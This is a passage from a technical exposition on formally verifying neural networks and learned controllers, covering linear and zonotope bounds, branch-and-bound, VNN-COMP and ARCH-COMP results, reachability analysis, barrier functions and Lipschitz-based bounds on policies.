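For our two units, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. For a lower bound, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. With slopes α and β for the two units, y ≥ (α − β)x. Choosing α = β gives the best bound, y ≥ 0. A tool can use any method to search for good slopes, because every slope in this range gives a sound bound and a poor search only makes the bound looser.

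Zonotopes, another popular domain, write each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If x = e₁, the tightest standard enclosure of ReLU(x) is ¼ + ½e₁ + ¼e₂, where e₂ is a new unknown that covers the error of replacing a bent line with a straight strip. The enclosure of ReLU(−x) is ¼ − ½e₁ + ¼e₃. In the sum, e₁ cancels and leaves ½ + ¼e₂ + ¼e₃, which lies in [0, 1]. The zonotope is looser than the interval for a single unit, since it allows ReLU(x) to be as low as −½, but it is tighter for the sum because it includes the dependence of both units on the same x.

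Relaxation alone often gives loose bounds. The function t = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½, then returns to 0 at x = 1. Even with the best slopes, linear bounds on the whole range give only t ≤ ¾. If we split the range at x = 0, both ReLUs output 0 on the left half, so t = 0 there, and the linear bound on the right half is ½, the true maximum.

A branch-and-bound tool computes a bound and, if the bound is too loose to prove the property, automatically splits the problem and tries again on each piece. A split may divide the range of an input or separate the cases where a chosen ReLU is on from those where it is off. The tool discards each piece once it has proved the property there. It stops when no pieces remain, when it finds an input that breaks the property, or when time runs out. Before counting an input as a refutation, the tool runs the actual network on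 it to rule out a spurious violation.

With unlimited time, this procedure answers every such question about a ReLU network. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, and *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes the general problem as NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice, the running time depends on how many pieces the bounds can eliminate early.

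### What verifiers can settle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured this since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools. A correct proof or refutation earned 10 points, an unresolved instance earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The table gives its results on six groups of instances and on the competition's two tracks as a whole.

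| Task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences from their embeddings (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 per network | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Small images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small images, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
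| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole regular track | | 1,493 (55%) | 1,082 (40%) | 124 (5%) |
| Whole extended track | | 491 (66%) | 115 (15%) | 143 (19%) |

The 5% unresolved on the regular track makes the method look slightly better than it is, because 1,080 of the 2,699 instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Without those instances, 65% are proved, 27% refuted and 8% unresolved.

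Network size alone does not determine how hard verification is. The tool settled every instance for VGG-16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 instances let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed. In a transformer, the attention mechanism multiplies varying quantities by one another, and linear bounds approximate products poorly. The transformer instances were also harder because their designers had removed every image that a simple method could verify or an attack could break. These percentages therefore apply to instances selected for a contest and do not measure the share of properties a verifier would settle on an engineer's own network.

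The competition also tests whether the verifiers are sound. A program can have a bug even when the mathematical method it implements is sound. One benchmark contains 50 false properties, with counterexamples hidden from the usual attacks. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50, but two other tools reported proofs of 12 and 18 of them.

Weaker methods made more mistakes. SobolBox samples a network's inputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled outputs stay clear of the forbidden region. It reported this for 795 of the safeNLP instances, and 382 of those verdicts were wrong when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples. NNV used a statistical method on CIFAR-100 and reported that 190 of the 200 properties held. Under the same rule, 19 of those verdicts were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues have a long-term goal for every tool to output a proof that a separate program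 can check, which would turn the tool's bound into a certificate.

The next edition was larger, with thirteen tools and 3,618 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Checkable proofs matter even more for a verifier that an AI system wrote, because they would let anyone trust its results without trusting its code. The largest network in the 2026 overview is again VGG-16, but the format for stating properties has become more expressive, and a property can now compare several copies of a network or different networks.

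### From one image to a range of situations

Most of the image instances concern local robustness. For a particular image x₀ and a small number ε, the property is

class(x) = class(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every pixel value i.

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof of robustness for an image shows that changing its pixels by up to that amount doesn't alter the label. The proof doesn't cover other images, even of the same object seen from the other side. The label may also be wrong, in which case the network gives the same wrong label throughout that range.

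"The agent never does X" is a much broader claim because it covers every input the agent can meet, including inputs that its own earlier actions bring about. Kaulen and colleagues include one benchmark, cersyve, that comes closer to testing such a claim, since its properties must hold throughout a bounded state space. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and its state spaces have two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve instances and refuted the other six.

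In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) tried to check three controllers over wide ranges of inputs. All three were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, CMARS divides radio capacity among groups of users, and Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data. Earlier studies had checked such agents at hand-picked points, but nobody knows in advance which situations are worth checking, or even the best action in most of them.

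Their solution is to compare the policy with itself. A symbolic property requires that

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in a region X and every permitted change s,

where π(x) is the action the policy takes on input x, f measures how far two actions differ in an undesirable direction, and d is a tolerance. One of the properties for Pensieve is that a faster connection must not lead to much worse video. This is a weak form of the "increasing function" constraint on the tank's valve, but here the weights have mixed signs, and a verifier has to find out whether the trained network behaves that way anyway.

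The framework builds two linked copies of the network, one for x and one for x + s, and lists the pairs of actions that would break the property. Pensieve has six quality levels, and the tolerance that Zangooei and colleagues chose forbids six pairs, each a drop of three levels or more. For each pair, a verifier checks whether any permitted x and s could produce it. If every pair is impossible, the property holds for the whole region. The researchers ran up to three verifiers on each question, with a limit of ten minutes.

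The results depended heavily on the size of the input region. With every input restricted to the middle 60–80% of its range, the tools settled most of the questions about Pensieve, but many more remained open at 100%. All three tools proved all three of Aurora's properties for the middle 70% of each input. Over the full ranges, two of them ran out of time and the third found counterexamples to all three properties. Because Aurora has nine inputs, the proved region fills only about 4% of the full input volume (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). It may contain more than 4% of the inputs the controller will meet, since real measurements tend to cluster, but it leaves out the extreme conditions in which people most want a guarantee.

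Refutations can be as valuable as proofs. For a version of CMARS with 30 possible actions, one verifier settled all 210 forbidden pairs for the robustness property, proving 208 impossible and finding real examples of the other two. In one counterexample, the controller assigns 3 units of radio capacity when the radio network is lightly loaded, but changing the inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes it assign 29. Testing with ordinary traffic would be unlikely to find this case.

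Zangooei and colleagues compared Pensieve networks with 27,142 and 103,174 parameters. The two earned nearly the same rewards, but verification left about 45% fewer questions unresolved for the smaller one, so engineers can sometimes prove more by training a smaller network, with little loss of reward. The researchers also checked versions saved during training and found that some properties they had proved at one stage were false at a later one, so a proof can't be relied on after the weights change.

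### Sequences of decisions

A symbolic property constrains one decision at a time, but proving that an agent never causes an accident also requires following the consequences of its decisions. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) does this for policies that choose among a few separate actions.

A predicate is a statement about the state that is either true or false, such as "x ≥ y". In predicate abstraction, an abstract state is a list of truth values, one for each predicate, and it represents every real state in which the predicates have those values. For example, the predicates "cell number ≥ 3" and "cell number ≥ 4" divide the corridor into its zones. Both are false in the near zone, only the first is true in the middle zone, and both are true in the far zone.

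The program draws an arrow from one abstract state to another if at least one real state in the first leads to a real state in the second through an action that the policy selects. In an example from Vinzent and colleagues, x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action that is available when x ≥ y lowers x by 1. Ignoring the policy, this action can make the predicate false, because it leads from x = y = 1 to x = 0 and y = 1. The predicate becomes false only if x and y are equal beforehand, and x must be at least 1 for the action to be possible, which leaves five states. If the network selects another action in all five, this action adds no arrow from x ≥ y to x < y. A constraint solver checks this by treating every unit of the network as an equation.

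The program follows the arrows from all the permitted starting states until it finds no new abstract states. If it never reaches an abstract state that contains an unsafe real state, the policy is safe for any number of steps. The argument is the same as for the corridor zones, except that the network's weights determine which arrows exist.

Solving the constraints exactly was too slow, so Vinzent and colleagues first let the integer variables take fractional values. If this relaxed problem has no solution, there is no arrow. If the solver finds a fractional solution such as x = 2.4, the program splits the problem into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and tries again, which is again branch-and-bound.

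The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each, and the tasks were puzzles with hazards added. In Blocksworld, a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. Its moves may fail, and it must never put too many blocks on the table. The method proved the policies safe from every starting state, using an abstraction that ignored the costs of moves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states. The other 61 may be dangerous or false alarms. For one of the puzzle networks, a separate search for short sequences of moves that lead to an accident found a real one, two moves long.

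In Racetrack, where a car must not hit a wall, the method proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which meant the abstraction no longer grouped any states together. Listing all the states took less than a second there, but on every other task it exhausted the four gigabytes of memory. Abstraction is therefore worthwhile only when the state space is large and many of its details are irrelevant to safety. The researchers also chose the predicates by hand, and a poor choice produces false alarms, just as the wrong zones do in the corridor.

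Counterintuitively, they found that adding a neural network to the model sometimes reduced the total computation needed for the analysis. Each arrow took longer to compute, but the policy never entered large parts of the state space, so with enough predicates the program had fewer arrows to consider than if it had allowed every possible action.

### How far this is from a language model

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Those transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, to make them easier to verify. Zangooei and colleagues likewise used a version of Aurora retrained with ReLUs, because many verifiers can't handle the smooth functions in the original. A developer who wanted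 to make a frontier model easier to verify in this way would have to change the model and show that it still worked.

More computing power would not close the whole gap. A language model runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input, so the analysis must again handle a loop. A summary that loosens slightly with every layer loosens further with every pass, until it allows any text. Feedback of this kind also occurs when a network controls a machine, and reachability analysis has its own ways of handling it. The specification is a separate problem, because "the user asks for the same thing in other words" is hard to write as a set of numbers, unlike "brightness changes by at most 1/255".

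The networks in the safeNLP benchmark classify sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, or requests for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark makes variants of a sentence by changing letters and words and by having another language model paraphrase it, then takes the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contains all the variants. A verifier checks whether a network with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved or refuted all 1,080 instances, but a point that refutes one may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

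## Envelopes and reachable sets

An engineer who doesn't know exactly how a learned valve responds to the water level may still know, for example, that the tank holds 80 to 100 litres and the tap delivers 4 to 8 litres a minute. Purely qualitative simulation can't use these ranges. Semi-quantitative simulation, an extension of QSIM, adds them to the model as upper and lower limits.

### The tank with numbers

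Kuipers uses those limits for the tank's capacity and inflow, without naming units. The function f that turns the amount of water into an outflow is unknown, but it lies between two known functions, which form its static envelope:

f_low(a) ≤ f(a) ≤ f_high(a) for every amount a.

Kuipers draws the envelope as a pair of curves. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose instead that f(a) lies between 0.12a and 0.16a.

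Qualitative simulation predicted three behaviours for this tank. A program called Q2 tests each one with interval arithmetic. It treats the behaviour as a set of equations, computes an interval for each quantity in every way the equations allow, and intersects the results. If an intersection is empty, no real numbers fit the behaviour, and Q2 deletes it.

- **Settling exactly at the brim.** The outflow equals the inflow, so it lies between 4 and 8. But a full tank holds 80 to 100 litres, so the envelope puts the outflow between 0.12 × 80 = 9.6 and 0.16 × 100 = 16. The two intervals don't overlap.
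- **Overflowing.** The net flow into a full tank would have to be positive, but it is at most 8 − 9.6 = −1.6.
- **Settling below the brim.** The outflow lies between 4 and 8, so the amount lies between 4/0.16 = 25 and 8/0.12 ≈ 67 litres. This is consistent with a capacity of at least 80, so Q2 keeps the behaviour.

Kuipers's own envelope gives the same result. Q2 is still guaranteed to keep every real behaviour, because it deletes only what contradicts the equations. Kuipers notes that probability distributions seldom directly contradict a behaviour, so they usually make it less likely without ruling it out.

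The proof that the tank can't overflow no longer holds if the controller leaves its envelope. If retraining the valve's network made a full 80-litre tank drain at only 7 litres a minute, a tap delivering 8 would make it overflow. If the controller left its envelope only at lower water levels, the water could settle at a different level, but the tank still couldn't overflow as long as the outflow rose with the level, because overflow depends only on the outflow when the tank is full.

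A dynamic envelope bounds a whole trajectory. The amount in our tank can rise no faster than 8 − 0.12a litres a minute and no slower than 4 − 0.16a. Solving these two equations for a tank that starts empty gives

25(1 − e^(−0.16t)) ≤ amount at time t ≤ 66.7(1 − e^(−0.12t)).

After ten minutes the tank holds between 20 and 47 litres, for any valve within the static envelope.

Two connected tanks require four equations, because each tank needs an upper and a lower limit. The upper-limit equations must use the smallest possible flow out of the first tank and the largest possible flow into the second, even though these are the same flow. According to Kuipers, dynamic envelopes are often tighter than Q2's intervals at first but eventually diverge and exclude nothing, so he recommends combining the two methods. Another program, Q3, tightens the intervals by inserting extra time points. Its predictions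 converge to the exact solution as the gaps between these points and the uncertainty in the model shrink to zero.

### An agent that may do anything

A static envelope bounds the responses an agent can make to each situation. If the agent's policy is completely unknown, we can still take the worst case over every action its actuators allow.

A vehicle starts at rest on a straight track, with motors that can accelerate it by anything from −2 to 2 m/s². The farthest it can travel forward in five seconds is ½ × 2 × 5² = 25 metres, under full acceleration throughout, and it can travel equally far backward. It is therefore within 25 metres of its starting point after five seconds, whether a person, a random number generator or a large neural network is driving. If we also know that the acceleration stays between 0 and 1 m/s², perhaps from a mechanical limiter or a proved bound on the network's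 output, the range narrows to between 0 and 12.5 metres ahead, a quarter of its previous width.

As with the corridor robot whose policy was unknown, the bound soon becomes loose. After six seconds, it can't rule out a collision with a wall 36 metres away. To get a lasting guarantee, we can identify the states from which the agent can still avoid the wall.

### Reachability as a game

A vehicle moving towards a wall at speed v can brake at 2 m/s² and stop within v²/4 metres. A tailwind that adds up to 0.5 m/s² can reduce the braking to 1.5 m/s² and lengthen the stopping distance to v²/3 metres, which is 12 metres at 6 m/s. If the wall is closer than that, the wind can cause a collision even if the driver brakes at once.

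*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which a disturbance can force the system into the unsafe region within a given time, despite the controller's best effort. Backward analysis finds these states by starting from the unsafe region and working back, whereas forward analysis starts from the initial states and computes where the system can go.

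Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such sets for a very general class of systems. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present it as a game between two players. The state x changes at the rate f(x, a, b), where one player chooses the control a to avoid the unsafe region and the other chooses the disturbance b to reach it. A function g measures the safety margin, for instance the distance to the wall, and is zero or negative inside the unsafe region. Let V(x, t) be the margin at the end of the game, at time 0, if play starts from state x at an earlier time t and both players do their best. V satisfies

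∂V/∂t + max_a min_b ∇V · f(x, a, b) = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the margin changes as the state moves. The controller maximises this rate and the disturbance minimises it. A computer solves the equation backwards from time 0, and V is negative at the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe region. This version only covers being in that region at the end, but a variant covers entering it at any moment, which is usually what matters for safety.

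The disturbance may depend on the controller's present action but not on later ones. Real wind doesn't depend on how anyone drives, but as Bansal and colleagues explain, one of the possible winds will be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to cover it.

The standard calculation assumes that the controller chooses actions to keep the system safe, so it shows that a safe policy exists, but not that a particular learned agent follows one. To cover an unknown agent, the analyst can let the opposing player choose the agent's actions, which gives the worst case over all policies. Alternatively, the engineer can add a supervisor that overrides the agent at the edge of the safe set. In our example, the supervisor brakes only when the distance to the wall falls to v²/3. If it measures the state accurately and acts without delay, the vehicle cannot hit the wall, whatever the agent's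 policy.

Bansal and colleagues describe a small four-rotor aircraft that ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm in flight under this kind of supervisor without crashing. The safety analysis treated the aircraft as a moving point. The system revised the analysis as the aircraft gathered evidence about the real disturbances, and the supervisor also intervened when confidence in the guarantee fell.

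The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to solve the equation. The usual method stores V at every point of a grid. With 100 values per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with six needs a trillion, and one with twelve needs 10²⁴. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. Some systems can be split into smaller parts that share a few variables, and Bansal and colleagues report using this method to get exact results for a ten-variable aircraft model.

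A neural network can also learn to approximate V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a small error near the boundary can make an unsafe state look safe. According to *ConDR* (2026), neural methods recover the exact function only in the limit where the equation's error vanishes over the whole domain. The supervisors in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* kept the system safe in every test in two case studies, but according to the paper, learned approximations don't automatically preserve the exact method's guarantee.

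### Following a network through time

If the network's weights are available, a tool can compute the reachable set of that one policy, which is smaller than the set for all policies. The tool starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the network may take from them, and feeds both into the equations of the plant (the physical system under control) to get the next set of states. It repeats this for each control step.

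The bounds can become looser at every step. Suppose a controller pushes a quantity x towards zero by adding u = −0.5x, so x halves each time. Starting from [−1, 1], a tool that uses separate intervals for x and u puts x + u in [−1.5, 1.5], the same loss of precision as with x − x. After ten steps, its interval extends to about 58 in each direction, so the system appears unstable even though the true values all lie within 0.001 of zero.

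Looseness also accumulates when the shape a tool uses to enclose a set doesn't fit the set. Suppose the tool uses upright boxes, and the set is a square from −1 to 1 in each direction that turns 45 degrees around its centre at each step. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. The tool then turns this larger box and encloses it again. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the tool's box extends from −16 to 16 in each direction. This is called the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues report that it made errors grow rapidly in early tools, which described sets as boxes.

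Newer tools describe the network's output as a polynomial in the state plus a small error, which preserves much of the output's dependence on the state. In the halving example, a linear formula is enough to give x + u = 0.5x exactly. Tools can also split the initial set into small pieces, or analyse several steps as one calculation without enclosing the set after each step. Both techniques give tighter bounds but require more computation.

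### What the tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests verification tools on neural controllers in a loop with a plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and twelve benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. The table shows results for three of the tools. "Open" means that the tool neither proved nor refuted the property.

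| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Steady a cart with a swinging weight (3 controllers) | 4 | 3 proved | 3 proved | 3 proved |
| Drive a simple car to a target | 4 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Avoid another aircraft (VerticalCAS) | 3, plus the last advice given | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
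| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 4 | 1 refuted, 1 open | 1 proved, 1 refuted | 1 proved, 1 refuted |
| Keep an airplane within limits | 12 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Control the rotation of a rigid body | 6 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | Proved | Proved | Open |
| Dock a spacecraft | 4 | Open | No result | Open |
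| Drive around an obstacle (2 controllers) | 4 | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved, 1 open |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | Proved for a smaller initial set | Open | No result |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. Two tools proved the quadrotor property, which has twelve variables, but nobody solved the docking task, which has four. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its safety limit, a nonlinear function of position and speed. The spacecraft appears stable in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grows explosively over the 40-second run. In the pole task, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 passes through the loop, and each pass can loosen the bound.

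Tools often succeed if they start from a smaller set of states. CORA proved the pole property after shrinking each variable's initial range to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only after shrinking each of six initial ranges to a hundredth of its original width. CROWN-Reach kept the full ranges, but split them into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, so one tool's failure is weak evidence that the controller is unsafe.

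Training can make a controller easier to verify. The obstacle task had two controllers, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the property for the first controller and about 2 seconds for the second. JuliaReach could prove it only for the second.

In VerticalCAS, a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice. The property should hold for every choice, but the analyses simplified the task by fixing the pilot's strategy as always the middle acceleration or always the worst one. For an aircraft whose initial vertical speed is −22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle choice and found a violation with the worst. A safety proof for the network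 can therefore fail to hold when the loop includes another decision-maker whose policy is unknown.

The fourth tool, immrax, proved properties in the car-following, cart and obstacle tasks, but for a model in which the network updates its control action continuously. The benchmarks instead hold each action constant until the next control step. With continuous updates, the single pendulum violates its specification, although the other three tools proved the original version safe. The immrax result for the rotating body is reported inconsistently, as a refutation in the summary table and a proof in the text and plot.

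The tools that also took part in 2025 proved and refuted essentially the same properties as they had then. The most notable progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### Working from both ends

A forward analysis becomes looser the longer it runs, so it helps to use a backward analysis for the last few steps. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do this in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, for controllers modelled on three of the ARCH-COMP tasks. They compute forward sets from the initial states for most of the run, and backward sets from the unsafe region for the remaining steps. If no forward set touches the unsafe region, and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets, the system stays safe for the whole run.

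The backward sets here must be over-approximations because they have to contain every state from which this network may cause an accident under some disturbance. Proving that the system reaches a goal instead requires an under-approximation, which contains only states from which the system is certain to reach the goal under every disturbance. Including even one state that doesn't qualify would invalidate the proof. The forward set must fit entirely inside this under-approximation.

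Running a network backwards is difficult because many states can lead to the same action. Akinwande and colleagues search for the smallest and largest value of each variable among the states that could lead to the target. They first search the system's whole operating range, then repeat the search inside the box defined by those values. For the rotating body, the resulting box had less than 1/2,900 the volume of the box from an earlier method.

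Combining the forward and backward analyses saved time only on some tasks. For the simple car, the forward method alone took between 1,158 and 2,928 seconds, depending on the size of the network, and proved both safety and arrival in one run. The combined method proved safety in 260 to 409 seconds and needed a separate run of similar length to prove arrival, but its total time was still less than half that of the forward method. For the rotating body, the combined method proved safety about 1.7 times as fast as the forward method, but took around twice as long to prove both properties. On the easy cart task, the backward analysis only added time.

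None of this makes it feasible to verify a controller with millions of parameters. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) avoid this problem for large models that plan a robot's path from images or written instructions. The large model proposes a path, and a separate network with at most 100 neurons steers the robot along it. Reachability analysis then proves that the robot stays safe on that path from every starting point in a given box, despite any disturbance up to a known size. Nath and colleagues store the verified paths in a library and choose among them at run time to imitate the large model. They tested the method on simulated vehicles, including a quadrotor with twelve state variables, and on a real wheeled robot. The guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the large model, but it covers only the paths in the library,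 and each new path needs its own proof.

### Why no method settles every case

The ARCH-COMP proofs cover fixed periods, from less than a second to 40 seconds. A theorem about unlimited periods applies to systems in which the agent's policy is a ReLU network and piecewise linear functions (functions made of straight pieces) give the possible next states for each action. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will eventually reach a given region, even if all the environments are deterministic.

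In the proof, the system imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. The system's state contains the machine's internal state, the symbol at the current position, and two real numbers whose decimal digits record the symbols to the left and right, nearest first. Suppose the machine writes a 1 and moves one cell right. If the right-hand number was 0.212, its first digit, 2, becomes the current symbol, and the number becomes 0.212 × 10 − 2 = 0.12. If the left-hand number was 0.02, the 1 becomes its first digit, and the number becomes (1 + 0.02)/10 = 0.102.

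Both ReLU networks and piecewise linear environments can carry out these operations. The system reaches the region labelled "halted" exactly when the machine halts, so a method that always answered the reachability question would also solve the halting problem. The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer has only finitely many states, but usually far too many to check one by one. For a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can answer the question even with unlimited digits, although the computation may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

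The theorem still allows a method that sometimes gives no answer, as every tool in the competition does. Such a method can prove that a system stays safe forever, as with the corridor robot, by finding a set that contains every initial state and no unsafe ones, and that the system can't leave in one step. The interval [−1, 1] is such a set for the controller that halves x, because one step takes it to [−0.5, 0.5]. The set may contain many states that the system never visits, so the method doesn't need to compute the exact reachable set.

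For systems that change continuously, a barrier function can define the set. It is negative throughout the safe set, and the analyst proves that it can't rise above zero. For the vehicle and the wall, take B = v²/3 − d, where d is the distance to the wall. While the supervisor brakes, the speed falls by at least 1.5 m/s each second even with the worst wind, so

dB/dt ≤ (2v/3)(−1.5) + v = 0.

B therefore can't increase during braking, and the vehicle stops before the wall, however long the agent has been driving.

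Finding a barrier function for a more complicated system is harder, and researchers often train a neural network to represent one. Manganaris and colleagues point out that such a network may satisfy the conditions on its training data but violate them elsewhere. Some methods therefore use a constraint solver to check the conditions over the whole state space and revise the network if the check fails.

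## How partial knowledge of an agent narrows the prediction

A supervisor that brakes in time keeps a vehicle away from a wall under every policy, so an analyst can predict this without knowing anything about the agent. More specific predictions, such as how far a learned controller will open a valve, require some knowledge of the policy. The analyst may know something about the policy's shape, have records of what the agent has done, or understand how its network computes an action. These kinds of knowledge support different bounds, which fail in different ways if the knowledge is false.

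### Limits on the shape of a policy

Suppose an engineer has tested the water tank's valve at two water levels, and the network opened it 30% at 40 centimetres and 50% at 60. These readings alone don't limit the opening at any other level, because a network can match both and still open the valve by any amount elsewhere. If the engineer also knows that the opening never decreases as the water rises, it must lie between 30% and 50% at every level between the two tested.

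Another useful assumption limits how fast the output can change. A policy π has the Lipschitz constant L if

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ L × |x − y| for all inputs x and y.

With L equal to 2 percentage points per centimetre, the two readings give the following limits.

| Water level | Opening never decreases | At most 2 points per cm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 30–50% | 20–40% | 30–40% |
| 50 cm | 30–50% | 30–50% | 30–50% |
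| 70 cm | 50–100% | 30–70% | 50–70% |

Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, use this calculation for an unknown plant, but the arithmetic is the same for an unknown policy. Their observations contain noise that lies somewhere between two known values, l and h. If the observed output at input xᵢ was yᵢ, the unknown function f satisfies

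maxᵢ (yᵢ − L‖xᵢ − x‖) − h ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ (yᵢ + L‖xᵢ − x‖) − l.

The analyst doesn't need to know how likely each amount of noise is. A new observation can only raise the lower limit, reduce the upper one, or leave them unchanged, so the over-approximation of the reachable set never grows.

Overestimating L only loosens the bound, but underestimating it can make the bound false. If the valve really moves from 30% to 50% between 40 and 45 centimetres and then stays there, it fits both readings, but its 50% opening at 45 centimetres lies outside the predicted 20–40%. Two readings that differ by more than L allows would reveal the mistake, but readings that agree with L don't confirm it, because the steepest observed slope is only a lower limit on the true constant.

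An analyst who knows the weights can calculate a safe value of L by multiplying the most that each layer can amplify a change. In the absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a change of 1 in x changes each first-layer unit by at most 1, and the second layer adds the two units, so the product is 2. The true constant is 1, because the two units never change at the same time. If ten layers each overestimated the amplification by a factor of 2, the calculated constant would be 1,024 times too large. Splitting the range at x = 0 recovers the exact constant for this network, as it did for the output itself. A designer can also rescale the weights during training so that no layer amplifies a change, which guarantees a small constant but restricts what the network can learn.

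Positive weights guarantee that a network is monotonic. If a network has both positive and negative weights, a verifier can try to prove monotonicity over a region of inputs by comparing two linked copies of the network, as Zangooei and colleagues did with Pensieve.

A policy that chooses among separate actions has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump when its input barely changes, as happened with the radio controller CMARS. But the network usually computes a score for each action and picks the highest, and the scores change gradually. If the highest score at a given input exceeds the others by at least m, and every score has Lipschitz constant L, the action stays the same for all inputs less than m/(2L) away.

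The method needs a great many readings when a policy has several inputs. To predict the valve's setting to within 5 points, the engineer needs a reading within 2.5 centimetres of every level, which takes 20 readings for a tank one metre deep. A controller with nine inputs, each needing 20 values, would require 20⁹ readings, or 512 billion.

### Observations that shrink or refute a model

*Semi-quantitative system identification* (Kay, Rinner and Kuipers, 2000) describes SQUID, a program that learns a model from records. SQUID starts with every equation that fits a qualitative model and its envelopes, and deletes those that the observations contradict. The usual method is instead to choose one equation with adjustable numbers and find the numbers that fit best.

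SQUID first divides the record into stretches in which a quantity rises or falls, separated by turning points. It fits a straight line to a short window of readings and accepts a rise or fall only if the slope is at least 3.5 standard deviations from zero. It then draws an envelope around the readings in each stretch and compares the result with the behaviours the model predicts. If no predicted behaviour matches, SQUID rejects the model. Otherwise, it intersects the observed and predicted envelopes and works backwards through the equations to narrow the model's unknown quantities.

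In one example, an object is thrown upwards with an unknown initial speed between 20 and 60. The readings were simulated using a speed of 50, with noise added. From these readings, SQUID raised the lower bound to 36.3 but left the upper bound at 60. A best-fit method would have returned a single speed, without showing the range of speeds still consistent with the data.

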